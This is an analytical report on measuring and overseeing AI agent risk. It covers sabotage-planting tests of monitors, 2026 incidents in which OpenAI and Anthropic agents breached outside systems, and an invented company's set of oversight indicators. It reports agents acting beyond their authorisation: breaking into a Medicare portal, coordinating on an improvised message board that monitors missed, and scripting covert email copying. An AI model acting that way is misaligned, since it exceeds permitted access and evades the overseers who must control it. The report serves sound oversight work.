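A test of a safeguard is easier to interpret, because the safeguard either stops an attempt or it doesn't. Testers check protection against misuse by trying to get the model to help with something it should refuse. Chan and colleagues propose a test of protection against the model itself, which involves instructing a model to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws in code or manipulate test results, and measuring the share of these actions that the company's oversight catches. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

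Because the tester tells the model to misbehave, the result depends less on whether the model would have done so unprompted. It still depends on the model trying as hard as it would in a real attempt, and it does not measure how often real attempts occur. Chan and colleagues add that testers must work in a sealed copy of the company's systems to avoid real damage, and building a realistic copy is difficult.

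The blocking rate also depends on the attackers' skill. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warned that testers may not match real criminals in expertise and creativity, and that no team can try every possible input. A high blocking rate therefore applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

Safeguard tests are still the best of the six kinds for setting thresholds. A company can improve its result by improving the safeguard, which is what the overseer wants, but also by choosing easy attacks. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the attacks and change them regularly.

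### Breaches that nobody had noticed

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are more directly relevant than test results because they happened outside the test environment, though often while the agents were being tested.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one case from documents the Australian parliament released. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

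OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". The government made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

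Two other cases had different timelines. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers a series of breaches by Anthropic's models.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
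| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

At the end of June, a count of known breaches of Australian government systems by AI agents would have been zero. By the end of September, the count for June would have been at least one, because OpenAI had since searched its records. The earlier zero therefore reflected what had been detected rather than how safely the agents had behaved.

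Late discovery can also make safety appear to improve. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 breaches every month, of which it finds 2 by the end of that month and a total of 8 by three months later. A chart drawn at the end of June will show 8 breaches for March and 2 for June, although the number of breaches has not changed. To avoid this, a company could count each incident in the month it happened, publish the date it was found, and compare months by the number of incidents found within the same length of time after each month ended.

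The cases also show why an overseer needs more than one source. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible, whereas the Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers monitor in several layers, including real-time filters and periodic log reviews that can find what the filters missed. An incident count should therefore come with a description of which logs were reviewed and how thoroughly.

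Each incident is worth investigating, whatever the total. ITPro reports that OpenAI revealed six other cases of its agents misbehaving a week before the Medicare case became public. An overseer who punished the company simply for the number of disclosures would give it a reason to search less carefully.

### Dividing incidents by usage

A count of incidents may rise simply because people use AI more. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust for this by building a rate comparable to road deaths per mile driven. Many of the contributors work for insurers or AI companies, and the study argues for a larger market in AI insurance.

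The incident index combined four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits about generative AI. The company disclosures include actions such as removing content and banning accounts. The usage index combined the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on AI models, with spending given double weight. Both indexes started at 1 in 2023.

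By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by just over 80 per cent, to about 0.196. It also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the series, and missing data for 2023 partly explains the exception.

Although the fall is large, Trout and colleagues call it "directional but not definitive" evidence that AI is becoming more reliable per use. They had only three years of data, and their incident index mixes actual harm, misuse attempts that companies stopped, and allegations in court. Better detection raises the counts in some of the series, while others miss more incidents as AI failures become routine and get less news coverage. Companies also have reason to keep their own AI failures secret.

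Under-reporting could explain the whole fall only if an incident had become about five times less likely to enter the records. A drop that large may be implausible, but nobody has measured how the likelihood changed. The study's one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's actions against harmful content grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12 per cent.

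The total number of incidents may have risen, as this index did, even if AI has become more reliable per use. The ratio also counts minor and severe incidents equally. Trout and colleagues note elsewhere in the study that the worst cases appear to be getting worse, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer of everyday errors could use the ratio with caution, but it is a poor proxy for catastrophic risk.

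### Safety effort and what staff report

Companies could also report how many people work on safety, how much computing power those people get, and how many of their safety goals they have met. These indicators measure activity, like the number of people trained at a refinery, so managers control them almost completely and can easily game them. A company could double its safety staff by moving people from other teams without making any model safer.

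Measures of effort are informative only when compared with the amount of work that needs doing. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it gets. If a company has 50% more people checking AI-written code but the amount of such code triples, each reviewer has twice as much to check. A report that gave only the number of reviewers would make it look as if oversight had improved.

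Effort measures are also hard for outsiders to check. Companies track computing power carefully, but in 2024 many stopped publishing how much they use for the main stage of training. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, but a falling number may mean that AI is replacing researchers, that the company has less money, or that its plans have changed.

Staff can report things that none of these figures show, such as a safety review that managers cut short. Surveys are cheap and repeatable, but Chan and colleagues warn that the answers are subjective. People may overestimate how much a new AI tool helps them, then underestimate its help once they are used to it. They may also play down how much they relied on AI for an important decision. Specific questions, such as whether anyone skipped a required review in the last month, are probably more reliable than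 a general question about whether the company is safe.

The number of whistleblower reports is a poor indicator because, like the number of reported near misses, it depends on how willing people are to report. The content of the reports matters far more, because a single credible report, like the unusually cold equipment at Longford, may be the best available warning even though nobody could calculate a rate from it. An overseer can test whether the reporting channel works by checking how many staff know about it and whether someone investigates each report.

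### Choosing among fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues give the most complete worked example of selecting AI indicators. They propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress and leave people less able to oversee it. They assess each metric for feasibility, limitations and sensitivity, meaning how much disclosing it might harm the company or its staff.

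| Metric | Feasibility | A main limitation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | High | Tests differ from real research | Low |
| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Depends on the people and tasks chosen | Low to moderate |
| 3. Share of planted sabotage caught | Low to moderate | Doesn't show whether AI would attempt it | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests of harmful tendencies | High | Models may recognise tests | Low to moderate |
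| 5. Computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Causes of improvement are unclear | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views on AI's usefulness | High | Subjective | Low |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Time isn't output | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Some defects escape notice | Moderate to high |
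| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | AI may evade detection | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Staffing changes for other reasons | Moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | Market conditions also affect it | High |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | High | Larger training runs also raise it | Moderate |
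| 14. What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

If a regulator kept only the metrics with at least moderate feasibility and no more than moderate sensitivity, seven would remain (1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 13). These would help show how much research AI can do and how much time people spend checking it, but not how many of the AI's mistakes or sabotage attempts get past those checks. The regulator would have excluded metrics 3, 9 and 10, which are the most relevant to such failures of oversight.

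Chan and colleagues instead suggest that companies report some sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Their candidates include real attempts at subversion and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Independent groups could estimate staffing and computing use from public sources, and design surveys for the companies to use.

They recommend reading the metrics in combination because each has weaknesses that others can partly make up for. For example, they would worry if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its work also contained more defects. An invented example shows what a single metric can miss:

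undetected sabotage = AI actions × share that are sabotage attempts × share of attempts missed

If a company's AI agents take a million actions a month, 1 in 100,000 actions is a sabotage attempt and oversight misses 20 per cent of attempts, the company will record 8 attempts a month and miss 2. If the agents later take ten million actions a month at the same rates, it will record 80 and miss 20. Someone who saw only the incident count might think the agents had become more inclined to sabotage, while someone who saw only the test results would see no change. If the company also tracked the number of actions, it could tell that the danger had grown because the agents were doing more.

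Combining the metrics won't correct errors they share. Companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention, and they suggest that independent groups corroborate the figures.

Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and a small increase in the share of work automated may greatly speed up research. For example, if a step that only people can do takes a tenth of the time in a research project, automating everything else can make the project at most ten times as fast. Automating that step too would remove this limit, while raising the automated share only from 90 to 100 per cent.

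### Do these indicators justify judgements of low risk?

Evaluators have used indicators like these to conclude that particular models pose little risk. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was an incremental improvement that posed little risk of automating AI research or copying itself beyond anyone's control. METR had already judged that small improvements on an earlier model were unlikely to create either danger, and it found no change in the new model's design or training that would alter that judgment.

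Evaluators can make this argument without a precise measurement if they have evidence that the model is far from being able to cause the harm, or that it differs little from models for which this has already been established. METR relied on similar reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's time horizon proved unusable. It said it concentrated on capability because it considered this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

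Kasirzadeh argued that the frameworks behind such judgements had not been shown to measure catastrophic risk at all. On this view, a safety level is an estimate of an unobservable risk, based on test scores and other signs, so its users need to show that it reflects the true risk and that different assessors would reach the same result. Kasirzadeh thinks that until better tests exist, developers should perhaps have to prove that their most capable models are safe before releasing them. The critique concerned the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, but the problem of measuring an unobservable risk remains.

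Kasirzadeh also warned that several models could be dangerous together even if each alone was below the threshold. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Testing one agent at a time would not have measured how they acted as a group.

The argument from small steps can fail because small increases in risk compound. If each of nine new models were 30 per cent riskier than the one before, every step would look small, but the ninth would be more than ten times as risky as the model at the start. Evaluators therefore need to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

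The Medicare case is a reason for caution about judgements that depend on monitoring. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal models as a positive sign. An internal OpenAI agent had broken into the portal a week earlier, and the company did not find out until its later review, which shows that the monitoring could miss a real intrusion for weeks. The case doesn't refute METR's assessment, which concerned whether OpenAI would notice more serious tendencies such as systematic power-seeking.

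The indicators can support a limited judgement that a model probably lacks the ability to cause a particular catastrophe, especially when several different tests agree, but they can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. As models become more capable, judgements of low risk will have to depend more on the models' tendencies and safeguards, and evidence about tendencies is becoming harder to trust. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence for each kind of indicator.

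| Indicator | Relevance | Controllability | Data availability | Independence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Medium; better at ruling out a danger than measuring it | High, but developers want high scores | Good | Medium; outsiders can test, on the developer's terms | Deciding which safeguards a model needs |
| Evaluations of harmful tendencies | Uncertain; models may recognise tests | High, but training may only hide the fault | Good in tests, poor in ordinary use | Medium; outside tests may share the same flaw | Finding faults, not proving there are none |
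| Tests of safeguards | High for the attacks tried | High | Medium; needs skilled testers and realistic systems | Good if outsiders choose the attacks | Setting thresholds |
| Incident counts | High for each incident, low for the total if detection is unknown | Mixed; a company can reduce incidents or detection | Poor; often late and incomplete | Weak unless affected organisations also report | Investigating causes and testing detection |
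| Measures of safety effort | Low | Very high | Good inside the company, poor outside | Weak | Finding shortages of staff or computing power |
| Staff surveys and whistleblower reports | Low for averages, sometimes very high for one report | Mixed; managers can fix problems or discourage reports | Good for surveys, unpredictable for whistleblowing | Medium; separate from managers' figures, but staff depend on the employer | Deciding where to look |

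## What would a set of indicators for one AI risk look like?

A board or regulator could build a set of indicators for one danger by starting from the safeguards against it, as HSE recommends for chemical plants. In this illustration, the danger is that a developer's AI agents act outside their authorised scope during testing or internal use. The company, its thresholds and its figures are invented.

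The company has four safeguards. Isolation keeps test environments separate from other systems, and permission limits give each agent only the access its task requires. Monitoring flags agents that go beyond their tasks, and incident response stops them and repairs whatever failed. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks are taking similar measures with their own agents, separating them from critical systems, limiting their credentials, getting better at spotting harmful activity, and making backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down.

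The board limits itself to two indicators per safeguard, or eight in all. HSE warns that busy managers quickly lose interest in a long list, and it advises a wider review if one safeguard has a problem.

### What counts as an event

In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months, alongside its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. California later sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a threshold for the number of incidents is meaningless if the same conduct could be counted as either 6 incidents or 80.

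The invented company therefore gives every agent a written authorisation for its task. It counts an out-of-scope action whenever an agent does, tries to do or prepares to do something its authorisation doesn't cover. Blocked attempts count, because the agent's instructions had already failed to keep it within its task.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a borderline case that OpenAI disclosed in November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The case would count as an event under OpenAI's definition, but its severity rating would be low because no email left the company.

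The agent's reasons don't affect whether an event counts. Chan and colleagues suggest recording whether an incident seems directed at a goal or results from something like a misunderstood instruction. This helps investigators, but the judgement is too uncertain to use in deciding which events to count. If many agents take part in one operation, the company counts one event and records the number of agents.

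The unit of exposure is the agent-hour, which is one agent running for one hour. Counting tasks instead would treat a five-minute job and a week-long project as equal.

### The eight indicators

All eight indicators count failures, so a higher figure is always worse.

| Safeguard | Indicator | Type | Exposure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 1. Test environments with a connection nobody approved | Failure in tests | Environments checked | Over 5% |
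| Isolation | 2. Agents reaching a system outside their test environment | Failure in use | Agent-hours | Any |
| Permissions | 3. Agents with a permission their task doesn't require | Failure in tests | Agents checked | Over 3% |
| Permissions | 4. Other out-of-scope actions | Failure in use | Agent-hours | Over 30 per million, adjusted for detection |
| Monitoring | 5. Planted out-of-scope actions that the monitor misses | Failure in tests | Planted actions | 95% upper bound over 1% |
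| Monitoring | 6. Out-of-scope actions that take over 24 hours to discover | Failure in use | Out-of-scope actions found | Over 10% |
| Response | 7. Drills in which agents run for over 5 minutes after a stop order | Failure in tests | Unannounced drills | Any |
| Response | 8. Agreed repairs that are overdue | Safety activity | Repairs due | Over 10% |

Indicator 6 measures the time from an agent's first out-of-scope action until the event reaches a duty officer with the authority to stop the agents, which may be long after somebody first notices it. OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May 2026 an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who responded to an incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. If the measurement had ended when the first employee noticed, discovery would have looked prompt. Axios'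 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the same failure to act on early signs.

OpenAI has published a figure comparable to indicator 7. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company says it can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. A drill could easily check this. But the figure excludes the time taken to detect a problem, and a fast stop is of little use if nobody knows that one is needed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

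The board, not the staff whose work is measured, sets the thresholds. These thresholds are judgements, because nobody has the data to calculate how much each failure adds to the chance of serious harm. The auditor in the next table is an outside firm that the company neither chooses nor pays.

| Indicator | Who produces it | Who verifies it | How the company could game it | Decision after a breach |
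|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved connections | Auditor | Regulator repeats some checks | Tidying up before a visit | Stop tests in environments of the same design until repaired |
| 2. Reaching outside systems | Security team | Auditor compares logs with outside reports | Calling the access authorised afterwards | Stop the tests, tell the regulator and investigate |
| 3. Excess permissions | Security team | Auditor rechecks a quarter of the agents | Writing very broad authorisations | Grant no new permissions until a second sample passes |
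| 4. Out-of-scope actions | Monitoring team | Auditor reclassifies a sample of alerts | Merging separate events | Suspend the kinds of task involved |
| 5. Missed planted actions | Auditor | A second evaluator checks that the cases are realistic | Tuning the monitor to familiar cases | Allow no growth in agent-hours until the monitor passes |
| 6. Late discovery | Monitoring team | Auditor checks times against the logs | Starting the clock at the alert | Cut agent-hours by a third until a full quarter meets the threshold |
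| 7. Slow stops | Response team | Auditor chooses the time and watches | Warning staff about a drill | Limit how many agents run at once until the team passes |
| 8. Overdue repairs | Safety manager | Auditor inspects a sample of finished repairs | Setting generous deadlines | Start no new agent projects in the affected area |

The auditor should check the written authorisations most closely, because if the company made them broader, indicators 3 and 4 would both improve without any change in the agents' behaviour. It should compare a sample of authorisations with the tasks they cover. It should also check what the agents can actually do, because Chan and colleagues warn that a company may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought.

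An auditor would need extensive access to do all this, and at least one company has begun to give it. ITPro reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, who may see monitoring systems, source code and training data when their work requires it. One of METR's assessments will cover monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

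### One quarter's figures

The company ran its agents for 2 million hours last quarter and 3 million this quarter.

| Indicator | Last quarter | This quarter | Result this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved connections | 2 of 60 (3%) | 1 of 60 (2%) | Within threshold |
| 2. Reaching outside systems | 0 | 0 | Within threshold |
| 3. Excess permissions | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | Within threshold |
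| 4. Out-of-scope actions, recorded | 24 (12 per million hours) | 54 (18 per million hours) | |
| 4. Out-of-scope actions, adjusted | 20 per million hours | 18 per million hours | Within threshold |
| 5. Missed planted actions | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0 of 300 | Within threshold |
| 6. Late discovery | 2 of 24 (8%) | 16 of 54 (30%) | Breach |
| 7. Slow stops | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Within threshold |
| 8. Overdue repairs | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | Within threshold |

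Last quarter the monitor missed 40 per cent of the planted actions, so the company replaced it. The new monitor flagged all 300. By the rule of three, it probably misses no more than 3/300, or 1 per cent, of actions like the planted ones.

This test is strict because a single miss breaches the threshold. Even a good monitor that misses only 1 action in 500 would fail in 45 per cent of quarters. After a single miss, the auditor could plant another 173 actions and pass the monitor if it flagged them all. This would cut the good monitor's failure rate to 22 per cent, while only slightly increasing the chance that a monitor that misses 1 per cent of actions would pass, from 5 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

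The recorded rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 12 to 18 per million agent-hours, but the new monitor explains the rise. Last quarter's monitor flagged 60 per cent of planted actions, so the estimated true total for the 24 recorded events is 24/0.6 = 40, or 20 per million hours. This quarter's monitor flagged almost all of them, so the estimated true total is 54, or 18 per million hours. Chance would typically shift the difference between these rates by about 5 per million hours, so the board has no good evidence that the true rate changed.

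Real events may be harder to detect than planted ones. If both monitors detect a fifth fewer of them, the estimates become 25 and 22.5 per million hours, and the comparison is much the same. But the comparison would mislead the board if the new monitor were better only at detecting the kinds of action the auditor plants.

Indicator 6 breached its threshold because the new monitor produced more alerts than the staff could read promptly, and 16 of the 54 events took more than a day to reach the duty officer. Under the board's rule, the company must cut agent-hours by a third, to 2 million a quarter. At the current rate, this would produce about 36 events a quarter. The staff handled 38 on time this quarter, so they should be able to keep up. The company can also hire more people to read alerts, but the limit stays until a full quarter meets the threshold, because one month would produce only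 about 12 events, too few to judge by.

Of an estimated 40 events last quarter, 22 (55 per cent) reached the duty officer within a day, compared with 38 of an estimated 54 (70 per cent) this quarter, so the board should not conclude that discovery has become slower. Last quarter's 8 per cent left out about 16 events that the old monitor never found. The decision is still justified because 70 per cent is well short of the standard, but the company shouldn't be penalised for replacing its monitor.

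Two results within their thresholds are also less reassuring than they look. No agent was found outside its test environment in 3 million hours, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 1 per million hours, or 3 a quarter. Even this bound may be too low, because thousands of copies of one model can share a fault and so aren't independent. For indicator 1, one failure in 60 checks is compatible with faults in up to about 8 per cent of environments, which is more than the threshold allows. The auditor would need 93 checks with only one failure to be confident that the share is below 5 per cent.

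### Two rejected candidates

The company's managers proposed reporting the number of staff trained in agent safety. The board rejected this because it measures activity and managers could raise it at will. In a worked example, HSE rejects the percentage of staff trained in emergency arrangements because it gives no information on how the system functions, and chooses instead the percentage who take the correct action in an emergency. The company's drills likewise test whether training has worked.

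The managers also proposed a count of days without a serious incident. If the company averages one such incident a year, it has a 78 per cent chance of a quarter without one. If the average doubles, the chance is still 61 per cent. The count doesn't adjust for growth in agent-hours, and it keeps rising after an incident that nobody has discovered. Because a single report resets the count to zero, staff would have a reason to hesitate before reporting an incident.

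### What to publish

The company could publish the whole table of quarterly figures, along with the definitions, thresholds and any decision that followed a breach. Chan and colleagues judge that overall results from oversight tests are less sensitive than breakdowns, which could reveal specific ways to attack a system.

There should be an exception for a weakness the company has not yet repaired. Last quarter's figure of 40 per cent would have shown that the monitor was easy to get past. The company could have announced only that it had breached the threshold, then published the figure after replacing the monitor. It would also have had to withhold the adjusted rate of out-of-scope actions, because anyone could compare it with the recorded rate and calculate the share missed.

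Auditors and the regulator should receive everything else, including the planted cases, the faults in particular environments, the agents' permissions and the full report on each event. The auditor should keep future planted cases secret from the company as well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly separates what an incident report should include from what a company should keep for investigators who ask for it. It lists activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools as useful for working out what contributed to an incident.

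The company might object that the table reveals its total agent-hours, which competitors could use to estimate how much it relies on AI. It could publish rates without counts, but readers would not be able to tell how uncertain the rates were. The auditor should at least confirm publicly that the rates are accurate and that the company has left out no serious event. OpenAI's reporting framework covers which cases the company will disclose, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting problems internally. Both are useful, but readers still need someone outside the company to tell them whether any cases are missing.

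### When to review the set

HSE suggests reviewing the full set of indicators every few years, which is too slow for AI. The board should review this set every year and whenever the company introduces a clearly more capable model, gives agents a new kind of access, has a serious incident or finds an event that none of the indicators covers. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits to combine periodic assessments with reviews prompted by new releases and serious incidents.

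Moving a model from training to internal use should also prompt a review. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet, but that staff can give models in internal use access to more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. A good record in training would therefore be weak evidence of low risk in internal use. If the board changes a definition, the company should report figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one quarter, so that readers don't mistake a change in counting for a change in safety.

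### What the set can't show

The indicators measure each safeguard separately, but one fault may disable several. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be robust and independent of one another. All eight indicators could be within their thresholds even if the monitor depended on the isolated system it was supposed to watch. An auditor could look for such dependencies by disabling one safeguard in a sealed copy of the system and checking whether the others still worked.

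The set also can't show how likely a catastrophe is or reveal unforeseen routes to one. The 1 per cent bound covers only actions like those the auditor planted. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, reports that OpenAI has recognised the same limit in its own fixed tests, which cover only known risks. The company also uses AI agents to search for unexpected problems, but what they find depends on how they search and doesn't show how often those problems occur in practice.

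For example, a monitor built to flag forbidden connections might have ignored the messages between agents on the improvised message board. The planted tests would have revealed this gap only if someone had already thought that agents might use a message board. The company should therefore also ask staff to report anything odd, and pay someone to read a sample of logs without a checklist.
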